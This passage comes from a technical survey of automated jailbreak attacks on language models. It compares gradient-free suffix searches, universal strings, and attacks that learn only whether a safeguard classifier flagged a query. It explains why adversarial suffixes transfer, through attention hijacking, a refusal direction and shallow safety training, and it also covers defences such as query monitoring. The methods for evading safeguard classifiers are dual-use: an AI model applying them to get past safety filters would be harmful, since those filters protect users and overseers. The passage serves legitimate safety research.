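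*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) provides the closest comparison of random search and GCG. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, both used the same string length, and each method had 250,000 loss evaluations and one try per request. Random search succeeded on 42% of requests and GCG on 45%, a gap smaller than the reported margins of error. The paper's complete method, RAILS, reached 80%, mainly because it chose the final strings differently. It stored every candidate from the search, tested 100 of them on the model, and used a judge to pick out those that worked. GCG could use the same selection process. The paper's headline comparison, 90.2% for RAILS against 43.9% for GCG, also allowed RAILS up to 20 strings per request.

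These comparisons gave both methods plenty of evaluations, but a good filter matters more when queries are tightly limited. Under the 25,000-query limit, Sitawarin and colleagues' random search, RAL, succeeded on 26% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, and PAL on 48%. With 50 requests, chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Each success cost an estimated \$0.60 with RAL and \$1.54 with PAL, partly because RAL doesn't need a second model. RAL probably also succeeded mainly on the easier requests, which would lower its average cost.

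### Universal strings from scores

Each search above produced a string for one request or one target sentence. A search for a universal string instead averages the score over several training prompts. Two studies have done this with real scores from commercial systems, but neither system was a chat model.

Hayase and colleagues attacked a moderation classifier that OpenAI offered in early 2024, which returned a score for each category of harmful content. They searched for a suffix using scores averaged over 20 harmful texts, then tested it on 554 others. The classifier failed to flag 99.2% of these, compared with 34% of the full set without a suffix, an increase of about 65 percentage points.

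In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) studied Jev, a commercial model that answers a developer's question about a document, such as whether a news story is about sport. Jev returns only a probability for each possible answer. The researchers searched for a short suffix by making random word-level edits and averaging the probability of the wrong answer over 10 documents. They ran a separate search for each of nine datasets, and the resulting suffixes reversed 114 of 264 correct decisions on new documents (43%). A neutral note of the same kind reversed none. Searching separately for each document succeeded on only 32% of documents, but each of those searches was limited to 2,000 queries, while a universal search could use about 50,000.

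Some suffixes also worked when the question changed. One, found on scientific papers with a question about computer science, reversed 90–100% of decisions in five other datasets, each with its own question. This was exceptional, since the average reversal rate over all 72 pairings of a suffix with another dataset was 18%.

Both attacks were black-box, and both produced universal strings, meaning fixed texts that each work on many inputs. They are still weak evidence about jailbreaks, because changing a classifier's decision only requires moving a number past a threshold, while a jailbreak has to get a model to write a complete and useful answer that its training discourages.

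### When only text comes back

An attacker who sees only text has to build a score from the written answer, which contains much less information than the probabilities. Early in a search, a swap can greatly lower the token-forcing loss while the model still writes the same refusal, so the attacker can't see the progress. Each query is also slower and more expensive because the target has to write enough of an answer to score.

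Lapid and colleagues built their score with an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If $u$ is the list for the model's answer and $v$ the list for the target text, their similarity is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The search averages this value over a random sample of training prompts.

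The search is a genetic algorithm. It starts with a population of random token strings and scores each one. To make a new string, it picks two strings at random and takes the better one as a parent, then does the same for a second parent. It joins the beginning of one parent to the end of the other and replaces some tokens at random. The best fifth of the population survives unchanged, and the process repeats. The algorithm needs only a score that tends to be higher for better strings, without gradients or probabilities.

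Similarity in meaning to a target response is an unreliable score. If the target is "Sure, here is a custard recipe", the refusal "I can't give you a custard recipe" may score higher than a plain "No" because it mentions custard. The search would then select strings that lead to wordier refusals, even though the assistant is no closer to helping.

Even so, Lapid and colleagues report very high success rates on held-out requests, averaging 94–96% on Vicuna-7B and 98–99% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, depending on the embedding model. Zou and colleagues' averaged suffix, found with full access to the weights, reached 84% on Llama-2. A search with far less information should not do better on the same task, and several details suggest that the task was easier:

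- The researchers instructed the model to answer "Sure, here is a..." if it knew the answer and "No, I don't..." otherwise. This makes the target opening a normal response.
- After contacting the researchers, Sitawarin and colleagues reported that Llama-2 had also received a custom system message that made it more likely to agree. The exact prompts and the code were proprietary.
- With no string at all, Llama-2 met the success criterion on 16.3% of requests and Vicuna on only 0.6%. In most other tests Llama-2 refuses more firmly than Vicuna, so the set-up had probably weakened its refusals.
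- The judge checked only for the target opening and the absence of certain refusal phrases. In one of the paper's examples of success, the model agrees to a dangerous request and then gives advice about controlling garden pests.

The method searches for a universal string, since it uses the same tokens with every request and is tested on new requests. It is not quite black-box, because it draws tokens from the target's own vocabulary and assumes control over the system message. Access to the vocabulary is a minor advantage, since an attacker could use ordinary words instead. Control over the system message matters more. Developers who use a programming interface often have it, but people typing into a chat service usually don't.

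*GAS-Leak-LLM* (Anifer, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) later tested a similar genetic search on two small open models, with much less success. Its score is −1 for answers that contain a refusal phrase. For other answers, the score is the similarity to the target text minus the similarity to a standard refusal. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the success rate rose from 6% with no suffix to at most 20%. On Qwen2.5-3B, the rate was already 93% with no suffix, and no suffix raised it. Anifer and colleagues describe Qwen2.5-3B as a base model, so it had little trained refusal to overcome.

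The −1 may explain part of the weak result on Llama. When a model refuses 94% of requests, nearly every early candidate gets the same score, so the search has little to guide it. The budget was also smaller, at about 20,000 answers per search compared with at least 50,000 for Lapid and colleagues. Like the earlier method, this one looks for one suffix for all requests and uses only the target's text. The final test included the requests used in the search among its 520, and the search score was also used to judge success, so the 20% could be too high.

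In *GASP* (NeurIPS 2025), Basani and Zhang (2024) trained a language model to write a readable suffix for each request instead of using a fixed string. They improved it with Bayesian search, which aims to learn as much as possible from a few queries. For each request, the language model writes a set of suffixes, each represented as a point in a space where similar suffixes lie close together. A statistical model then uses the scores so far to predict the score of every untested suffix and the uncertainty of each prediction.

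The search uses both the predicted score and its uncertainty to choose its next query. Suppose one custard suffix has a predicted score of 0.50 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and another has 0.40 with an uncertainty of 0.30. A simple rule is to add the two numbers, which gives 0.55 and 0.70, so the search would test the second suffix. Its predicted score is lower, but its actual score could be much higher. After the search, Basani and Zhang train the generator to prefer the suffixes that scored well.

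The scores come from another language model, which grades the target's answer on 21 questions about harmful content. Basani and Zhang also used this grader as a judge in the final test on 100 new requests, alongside StrongREJECT:

| Target | Own grader, ten tries | StrongREJECT, ten tries | StrongREJECT, one try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 82% | 84% | 56% |
| Falcon-7B | 100% | 99% | 53% |
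| Llama-2-7B | 64% | 31% | 15% |
| Llama-3-8B | 71% | 34% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 31% | 7% |

The judges give similar results on the two lenient models after ten tries, but on the three Llama models the method's own grader reports about twice as many successes. The search may have found prompts that score well with its grader without producing more useful answers. Basani and Zhang instead argue that StrongREJECT is too strict and misses subtle jailbreaks. Human labels would settle the question. The number of tries also affects the comparison, because several rival methods had only one. With one try each, GCG scored 17% on Llama-2 by StrongREJECT, slightly more than GASP.

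GASP writes a different suffix for each request and never tests one fixed string on all of them, so it is not a universal attack. Its trained generator does generalise, but an attacker would have to share that generator instead of a line of text. The method is black-box because it uses only the target's answers, but the attacker must also run or pay for two other language models. *SALSA* (2026) also learns a distribution of suffixes, but it samples from that distribution without conditioning on the request, so an attacker could reuse any of its suffixes as a fixed string.

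### What the provider's interface returns

The provider usually decides whether an attacker can see scores or only text. The same model could return the probability of every token through one interface and only text through another. In early 2024, according to Sitawarin and colleagues, Cohere returned log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary, OpenAI's chat interface returned them for the five most likely tokens, and Anthropic returned none.

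OpenAI's interface changes in 2023 and 2024 show how a provider can move an attacker from one setting towards the other, and so make the search harder, without changing its models. At first, customers could get log-probabilities for text they had written themselves, including a target opening, which gave attackers the exact loss directly. Hayase and colleagues report that OpenAI removed this feature around September 2023. Attackers could still estimate the missing values indirectly at a higher cost, but a further restriction in March 2024 greatly increased that cost.

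Providers also adopted such restrictions to protect their models' weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used detailed outputs to recover one layer of weights from several commercial models. They told the providers before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

Restrictions also affect legitimate customers. Carlini and colleagues list uses for the restricted features, such as controlling which words a model may write. They doubt that providers can hide all of this information in the long run, partly because customers want it. *TASO* reported that OpenAI still returned some log-probabilities in late 2025.

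Sitawarin and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much protection a provider would gain by returning only text. They compared PAL with TAP, a text-only attack in which one language model keeps rewriting the prompt for another. PAL succeeded on 48% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, and TAP on 4%. On the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the rates were 74% and 58%. Removing scores would therefore have helped much more with Llama-2, which was harder to jailbreak. The comparison is imperfect because TAP and PAL differ in more than their access to scores, and TAP's Llama-2 result comes from an earlier paper with slightly different rules for counting successes.

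Hiding scores also doesn't stop an attacker from using strings they have already found or can find on an open model. Some providers can't hide scores without changing what they sell. Jev's customers, for example, pay for its probabilities. A moderation service, however, can report only whether it flagged a text, which limits an attacker to one bit per query.

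## Black-box search with yes-or-no feedback

Researchers who study image classifiers call attacks that use only binary feedback "decision-based" or "hard-label". A classifier that gives one-bit answers still computes a score, but it compares the score with a threshold and returns only the result. Suppose the cooking assistant has a classifier that flags any request scoring 0.5 or more. An attacker asks for custard and changes the added string one token at a time:

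| String | Score inside the classifier | What the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|
| "blick dorp wug" | 0.97 | Flagged |
| "tarn dorp wug" | 0.91 | Flagged |
| "tarn olu wug" | 0.74 | Flagged |
| "tarn olu fip" | 0.46 | Not flagged |

An attacker who saw the scores would see that every swap helped and keep each one. With yes-or-no feedback, the first two swaps look as useless as a swap that made the string worse. The attacker has no reason to keep "tarn" or "olu" and may never try the third swap on a string that contains both. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) illustrates this with a small network whose loss is a smooth surface when the attacker sees scores and a series of flat steps when the attacker sees only the label.

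Before searching for suffixes, Liu and colleagues tried a range of standard prompt-injection phrases on the decision model Jev. None changed a correct decision in 10,240 paired tests, so an attacker who saw only the decisions could not have told which phrase came closest. The suffix search, guided by Jev's probabilities, then reversed about a third of the decisions it targeted. Nobody ran the same search with the decisions alone, so these results don't show how much the probabilities helped.

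### The minimum number of answers

Information theory gives a lower limit on the number of queries. Carlini and colleagues used the argument in their work on stealing model weights: divide the information the attacker needs by the most that one answer can supply. Suppose the attacker must identify one particular string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are $50{,}000^{20}$ candidates, so the attacker needs

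$$20 \times \log_2 50{,}000 \approx 312 \text{ bits}$$

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so obtaining 312 bits takes at least 312 queries. A score reported to six decimal places could carry up to 20 bits, which would reduce the minimum to 16 queries.

The figure of 312 assumes that every question splits the remaining candidates in half, as in a perfect game of twenty questions. Real queries are much less informative when nearly all of them get the same answer. If a proportion $q$ of queries pass and the rest are flagged, the average information per answer is at most

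$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

This is one bit when $q$ is a half, but only 0.011 bits when one query in 1,000 passes. The minimum for the same string is then about 27,000 queries, and it rises to about 1.7 million if one query in 100,000 passes.

However, an attacker can use any string that works. If one string in a million works, finding one requires only about 20 bits of information. Nobody knows that proportion for a well-defended system, so these calculations show how the required effort grows but can't be used to predict how long an actual search would take.

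In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) estimated how much each reply from seven language models revealed about whether an attack would succeed, and counted the queries that adaptive attacks needed. The number of queries was nearly inversely proportional to the information each reply revealed. Attacks took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the answer's text, about a hundred when the interface also returned token scores, and a few dozen when it showed the model's full reasoning.

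Even the most restrictive of these settings returned text, which carries more information than a yes-or-no answer, so a thousand queries is probably too few for binary feedback. The study also used a loose test of success, counting any answer that a moderation tool flagged as harmful, and it did not look for universal strings.

One of its formulas is also wrong as stated. For an unknown that is a single yes or no, it gives a minimum of $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)/I$ queries, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error rate and $I$ is the bits per query. One query carrying one bit can reveal such an unknown without error, yet the formula gives a minimum of seven for an error rate of 1%. The paper's separate bound for long strings does not have this problem, and gives about 308 answers for the example above at the same error rate. The measured trend does not depend on either formula.

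### Waiting for the first flip

At the start of a search against a strong classifier, every candidate may be flagged. If one random change in 100,000 flips the answer, the attacker needs 100,000 queries on average to find a candidate that passes. Half of such searches would find one within about 69,000 queries, but one in twenty would still have none after 300,000.

Until the first flip, the attacker cannot rank the candidates, so the search is no better than guessing. An attacker who could see scores would have received 100,000 of them in the same time. If 1% of the changes lowered the score, about 1,000 would be improvements, and the attacker could have started building on the first after about 100 queries.

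### Building a score from counts

Once some queries pass, an attacker can turn yes-or-no answers into a rough score for a string by adding it to $n$ requests and computing the share that pass. This share estimates the string's universality if a pass counts as a success. If "blick dorp wug" gets 40 of 100 dessert requests past the classifier and "tarn dorp wug" gets 43, the second string looks slightly better.

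The count moves in steps, however, and each value takes $n$ queries. It is also as noisy as any other sample mean. The usual formula for the number of queries needed to tell two success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ apart is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

for each string. The 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference where there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The table applies this to a string that succeeds half the time. The last column gives the total for 512 candidates, the number that GCG compares in one step.

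| Success rates to tell apart | Queries per candidate | Queries for 512 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 90 | 46,000 |
| 50% and 60% | 380 | 197,000 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 | 800,000 |
| 50% and 51% | 39,000 | 20 million |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many queries. Most single-token swaps probably make little difference, so an attacker who applied this standard could use 800,000 queries on one step of the search. Even then, if none of the 512 swaps had any effect, about 13 would appear to be significant improvements by chance.

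As with averaged losses, testing both strings on the same requests means the comparison needs fewer requests. Suppose the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, and a swap gets an extra 5% of requests through without losing any. Only the requests whose answers change matter, and six changes in the same direction are enough for significance at the 5% level. About 160 requests would give an 80% chance of seeing at least six. This is the best case, because a swap that helps on some requests usually hurts on others.

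Counting successes also fails when they are very rare. If a string works on one request in 1,000, a test on 100 requests will show no successes about 90% of the time, which is the same result a string that never works would give. The attacker then has to wait again for the first flip from no to yes.

### Following the boundary of an image classifier

Attackers on image classifiers avoid waiting for a first success by starting with an image that already has the wrong label. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. They describe it as the first effective attack of this kind on deep networks for natural images. To make a classifier mislabel a photograph of a cat, the attack starts with random noise that the classifier labels as something else. It then takes small random steps that bring the noise closer to the photograph, and undoes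 any step that makes the classifier label the image a cat. The final image looks almost exactly like the photograph but still has the wrong label.

The yes-or-no answer shows only whether a step is allowed. The search minimises the distance between the two images, which the attacker can calculate without a query. On three large image classifiers, the final changes were about as small as those found by the best gradient-based attacks, but the search needed many more queries.

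Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, made better use of the answers. Their method first finds a point on the boundary between the two labels by binary search. It blends the original image with the mislabelled one half and half, checks the label, and keeps the half of the line on which the label changes. Ten such queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the original distance. At that point $x$, the method tries $B$ small steps of length $\delta$ in random directions $u_b$ and computes

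$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x+\delta u_b)\,u_b$$

where $\phi$ is $+1$ if the new image has the wrong label and $-1$ if it has the right one. Directions that lead further into the wrong label count positively and the others negatively, so the average points approximately along the gradient. The estimate works only near the boundary. Far from it, every $\phi$ has the same sign, and the average is just the average of some random directions.

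The best direct comparison of scores and labels comes from Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*. They attacked one image classifier with 1,000 categories and tried to make it assign a randomly chosen wrong label. What changed was how much the classifier returned:

| What each query returned | Success rate | Median queries |
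|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

Removing all the scores multiplied the number of queries by more than 200. At the price one commercial image service charged at the time, the median attack would have cost about \$22 with all the probabilities and \$6,500 with labels alone. Most of the increase came from losing the last remaining probability. Without it, Ilyas and colleagues had to compute a substitute score by adding random noise to the image many times and counting how often the target label remained, so each score took many queries.

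The factor of 200 is specific to those methods and that task. By 2020, *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* studied label-only attacks with fewer than 1,000 queries, so some of the original gap was due to inefficient algorithms. The goals also differed, and forcing a particular wrong label is harder than causing any mistake.

Hogan and Kailkhura extended the boundary idea to universal patterns. For a given pattern, they measured how strong it had to be to change the labels of a chosen share of the training images. This strength varies smoothly as the pattern changes, even though each label is all or nothing, so an ordinary search can reduce it. With 100 training images and ten rounds of binary search, one measurement takes up to 1,000 queries, and each update of the pattern compares two measurements. Requiring the pattern to fool every training image proved too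 difficult to optimise, so they required it to fool only a share of them or combined the separate distances for each image.

The patterns changed the labels of up to 100% of 1,000 test images. The highest rates need careful interpretation because they came from stronger, more visible patterns and the classifier had only ten categories. Random guessing would already change about 90% of its labels.

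These attacks also assume that the same input always gets the same answer. According to *PopSkipJump* (2021), they usually fail if the answers are even slightly noisy. An attacker can repeat each query and take the majority answer, but if the correct answer comes up only 55% of the time, a reliable majority takes about 270 queries. A chat model that samples its output at random could cause the same difficulty. However, randomness alone is a weak defence. *PopSkipJump* adapts the search to the noise, and several published defences that randomise the classifier offered almost no extra protection against this search.

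### Why text is harder

The boundary methods rely on arbitrarily small changes. With images, an attacker can keep halving the distance between any two. But there are only six ways to mix "blick dorp wug" and "tarn olu fip" by taking each word from one or the other, in order, and the yes-or-no answer may flip back and forth among those six strings. The attacker therefore can't get as close to the boundary as desired or test very small steps around it.

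Starting points are also much harder to find for jailbreak strings than for images. An image attacker can get a mislabelled input immediately by using random noise or a photograph of something else, and then only has to make the change less visible. Someone looking for a jailbreak string usually doesn't care how it looks, but has no working string to start from and improve.

*Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) adapted the image approach to text classifiers. The attack replaced words with random synonyms, up to 30% of the text, until the classifier changed its label. A genetic algorithm then restored original words or chose closer synonyms while keeping the wrong label. As with images, the attack used the label only to accept or reject candidates. The algorithm selected among the accepted ones by their similarity to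 the original text, which the attacker can calculate without querying the classifier.

Using only synonyms keeps the meaning roughly the same and shrinks the search, but a sentence of 20 words with 50 synonyms for each still has about $10^{34}$ versions. Most hard-label methods choose one word at a time and don't revisit the choice, which can exclude good combinations. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) instead samples combinations and counts how often changing the word at each position has coincided with a flipped label. These counts roughly indicate which positions matter and are used to direct later samples towards them.

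Both studies alter one text at a time, starting from a version in which random synonym swaps have changed the classifier's decision. Random swaps don't provide that starting point when a classifier flags nearly every attempt, and a universal string also has to work on other requests. These difficulties made it reasonable to hope that hiding everything except the flag would stop an automated search.

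### The trail of flagged queries

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated attack got past two deployed safeguard classifiers using only flagged-or-not feedback. The classifiers were Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The attack also got past them on questions that the search had not used.

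The searches took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system and 800,000 against OpenAI's. Each set of queries cost only a few hundred dollars, so price would not stop many attackers. Flags are a bigger obstacle. An attacker learns nothing from a query that is certain to pass, so the search has to include requests that the classifier may flag. UK AISI confirms that its search produced many flags. If half of 660,000 queries were flagged and the provider closed an account after ten flags, the attacker would need 33,000 accounts.

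UK AISI used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, and it expects that ordinary accounts would probably have been banned. The attack took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with UK AISI's help. The result shows that the classifiers' answers contain enough information for an attack, but not that an ordinary customer could have completed one unnoticed. Both companies have since added measures against the attack.

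To notice such a search, a provider must look at many queries together, because any single query may resemble a user's harmless mistake. Chen and colleagues warned in 2019 that a service might treat a burst of similar queries as fraud. *Blacklight* (2020), a defence for image classifiers, detected Boundary Attacks after fewer than 40 queries on average, because the attacker kept sending nearly identical images. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues found in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) that linking related requests across accounts also helped catch repeated jailbreak attempts against language models, although a determined attacker could still disguise them.

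The provider has the best chance of catching an attack while the search is running, because the classifier doesn't flag a finished string that works. If the search runs on a surrogate model, the provider has no record of it.

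## Why one string works on many prompts

The token-forcing loss doesn't explain why a string found on one request would work on hundreds of others, so the explanation has to lie in something the requests share. Much of what a model does when it refuses is the same across requests. The same template tokens follow the request, a similar internal signal rises, and the answer opens with the same few words. Researchers have traced universality to each of these shared parts and have also studied what effective strings have in common.

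### Attention hijacking

In each layer of a language model, only the attention step carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Through this step, the template tokens between the user's text and the model's answer receive information from the system prompt, the request and any added string. Ben-Tov and colleagues argue that a successful GCG suffix supplies so much of this information that the request contributes little, an effect they call hijacking.

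They measure it with a dominance score. In a given layer, let $y_i$ be the list of numbers that attention carries from token $i$ to the last template token, and let $Y$ be the sum of these lists over all tokens. For a part $T$ of the input, such as the string, the score is

$$D_T = \frac{\big(\sum_{i \in T} y_i\big) \cdot Y}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}$$

The dominance scores of all the parts add up to 1. Suppose "blick dorp wug" contributes (3, 0), the custard request contributes (0, 1), and nothing else contributes. Then $Y$ is (3, 1), the string's dominance is 9/10, and the request's is 1/10.

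On 30 harmful requests to Gemma2-2B, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other added texts, including random words, instructions about style and a handwritten jailbreak telling the model to open its reply agreeably. High dominance doesn't prove that the model's behavior depends on it, so the researchers also intervened in the model.

One experiment blocked attention from the string to one later group of tokens at a time in 1,000 successful jailbreaks. Blocking the route to the template tokens made nearly every attack fail, while blocking other routes did so only occasionally. To check whether the string needs this route only to produce the word "Sure", the test was repeated with answers forced to begin with "Sure" or with filler tokens, and the results were much the same. Even with a full agreeable opening prefilled, blocking the route defeated more than 60% of the attacks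 for most strings.

They then tried the reverse on 300 pairs of attacks, each with one successful and one failed attack on the same request. They copied what attention had delivered to the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded. Also copying the values for the first few tokens of the answer helped only slightly, which places most of the effect at the template tokens. The test doesn't isolate the string's dominance, because the copied values also include whatever attention delivered from the rest of the prompt.

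The team averaged each string's dominance over a set of requests and compared this "hijacking strength" with the string's universality, the share of requests on which it worked. The rank correlation was 0.55 across 350 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, in the layer where the link was strongest, and 0.62 across 100 suffixes for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The link also held when they measured dominance only on attacks that the model had refused, so it is not just a by-product of successful attacks.

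A correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation in ranks. The reported confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.62 is probably too narrow, because some of the suffixes came from the same search.

Two further experiments changed the amount of hijacking. In the first, the team added a reward for attention from the template tokens to the string, then searched on single requests as before. In the second, they kept the strings unchanged and divided the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's text to the template tokens by ten.

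| Model | Average universality, ordinary GCG | With hijacking rewarded | Attack success before suppression | After suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 11.2% | 20.9% | 60% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1% | 9.5% | 60% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.1% | 38.6% | 60% | 16% |

The starting rate is 60% for every model because the team chose the 1,500 test prompts to give that figure. Suppression had little effect on ordinary use, lowering scores on a general knowledge test by at most one percentage point.

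The suppression test is good evidence that these attacks need hijacking to succeed. It is weaker evidence about universality, because it measured success over a mixture of prompts rather than how many requests each string still worked on. The reward experiment tested universality directly. Its effect was clear on two models but within the margin of error on Qwen2.5. The experiment is not conclusive, because changing the search objective could have produced better strings for some other reason. Hijacking is therefore a likely cause of universality, but probably not the only one.

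### A single direction for refusal

A string that takes over the template tokens must also change something there that leads the model to answer. The best candidate comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. For each of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, they averaged the internal activations on harmful requests and subtracted the average on harmless ones. The result is one direction $r$ per model. Scaling it to length 1 gives $\hat{r}$, and they removed it from every activation $x$:

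$$x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r}$$

The models then answered many harmful requests that they had refused before. Adding $r$ made them refuse harmless requests, including one about the benefits of yoga.

If refusal depends on one number, a string could work on many prompts by lowering that number. Suppose the cooking assistant refuses whenever its activation along the refusal direction is above 2, and that requests for custard, trifle and meringue recipes score 3.0, 3.5 and 6.0. A string that lowers every score by 2 would bring custard and trifle below the threshold but leave meringue at 4.0, so the assistant would still refuse that request. The string wouldn't need to have anything to do with desserts. On this account, strings that lower the score more should work on more requests, and requests that start with a lower score should be easier to jailbreak.

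Both predictions held in a large test by Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 requests for four models, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model, and tried the suffixes on the other requests. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation in success. Accounting for differences in suffix strength and request difficulty as well raised this to more than 60%. Whether a string works on a new request therefore depends mostly on how strong the string is and how easy the request is, and very little on how similar the new request is to the original. Changes at right angles to the refusal direction also mattered on some models, so the component along that direction does not fully explain success.

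Arditi and colleagues tested one adversarial suffix on Qwen-1.8B-Chat with 128 harmful requests. The suffix lowered the signal along the refusal direction to about the level seen on harmless requests, while a random suffix left it high. The adversarial suffix also shifted attention from the request to itself in the eight attention heads (parallel units within each attention step) that normally added most to the refusal signal. Ben-Tov and colleagues later measured the same pattern across many strings. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their own result comes from one string on one small model.

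Their results also suggest that refusal has more than one source. When they edited the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat to remove the direction, the model gave harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests without a system prompt but only 22.6% with its default one. If refusal depended entirely on that direction, the system prompt should have made little difference.

Later work found more directions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 sets of requests that a model might decline, including harmful, incomplete and impossible ones. The directions for these sets were clearly different, but strengthening any of them raised the refusal rate in nearly the same way.

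That finding seems to support the simple account after all, but a jailbreak string has to lower refusal, and the differences reappeared when refusal was lowered. After Joad and colleagues removed the direction for harmful requests, the models still declined roughly 30–50% of the requests that call for refusal for reasons unrelated to safety, such as being incomplete or impossible. A shift along one direction may therefore be enough to prevent most safety refusals without preventing refusal in general.

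### Safety training that acts on the first words

The shallow-training account explains why developers' training would leave refusal so dependent on one signal at one point, which the other two accounts do not. As the prefilling experiments showed, safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, and those tokens hardly vary between requests. In tests by Qi and colleagues on 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its answers with either "I cannot" or "I apologize". A string that makes those openings unlikely therefore removes a feature that nearly all the refusals share.

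Safety training can change only the first words of an answer, because that is enough to make a harmful answer improbable. The probability of an answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. If training reduces the probability of a harmful first token to zero, the probability of the whole answer is zero, even if the rest would be certain to follow that token. Ordinary training does little to correct this, because people don't write examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening for further training to penalise.

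Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. When a model learns to predict a token to which it currently gives probability $p$, the correction to that token's score is proportional to $1-p$. Suppose an untrained cooking assistant gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.02 as the first word of its answer, so the correction is 0.98. Once the answer reads "Sorry, I can't help with", the assistant may give "that" a probability of 0.95. The correction is then only 0.05, so most of the learning happens at the start of the answer.

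The proof assumes that later tokens are almost certain, but in measurements on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, their probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5. The training signal therefore weakens along the answer but doesn't vanish. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) proposes a different cause for the stronger signal at early tokens. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so they receive training signal from the whole answer.

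If shallow training fully explained why the strings work, deeper training should defeat them. Qi and colleagues' retrained model, which had learned to recover from harmful openings, gives a partial test. Prefilling almost stopped working on it, but GCG's success rate on the 330 requests fell only by about half, from 36.5% to 18.4%. GCG may have held up better partly because its search, unlike a fixed opening, can adapt to the retrained model. The result still agrees with the attention-blocking experiments, in which the strings continued to have an effect after the opening was in place.

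Fixing depth alone may also not be enough. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful passage in the middle of a refusal and found that the model could continue it, even after a long stretch of refusing. An adversarial string can't insert text into the answer this way, but the experiment shows that the model's tendency to continue whatever has begun extends beyond the first words of the answer.

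Safety training need not be shallow. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), staged training nearly tripled the suppression of unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens, on average across three models. However, *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow.

### Strings as a distribution

*SALSA* hypothesises that successful suffixes are samples from an underlying distribution, which a generator can learn from examples. The training data were 1,686 GCG suffixes from the collection that Ben-Tov and colleagues released, about three quarters of them optimised on Gemma2-2B. A small neural network learned to compress each suffix into a list of numbers and reconstruct it. Feeding it random numbers then produces new suffixes without reference to any request.

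Trying 100 generated suffixes on each of 100 requests to Llama-2-13B-Chat produced at least one success for 96% of the requests. With one suffix per request, the success rate was 5%. The next table compares the reported rates with those expected if each try had an independent 5% chance of success.

| Suffixes tried per request | Reported success | Expected from independent 5% tries |
|---|---|---|
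| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% |

The match is close, so the 96% is about what many weak strings would achieve together. Judge errors, which add up over 100 tries, could also account for some of it.

A control experiment tested whether the generator had learned anything beyond its training examples. Against GPT-4o, 100 suffixes drawn at random from the training data succeeded on 32% of requests, compared with 45% for 100 generated ones. With 100 requests in each test, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time, if the two tests are treated as independent. This is weak evidence that the generator improved on its examples.

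The paper also gives a theoretical argument. Let $p_A$ be the distribution of the training strings, $p_\theta$ that of the generated ones, and $\text{Succ}$ the average universality of strings drawn from a distribution. Then

$$\big|\text{Succ}(p_\theta) - \text{Succ}(p_A)\big| \le \text{TV}(p_\theta, p_A)$$

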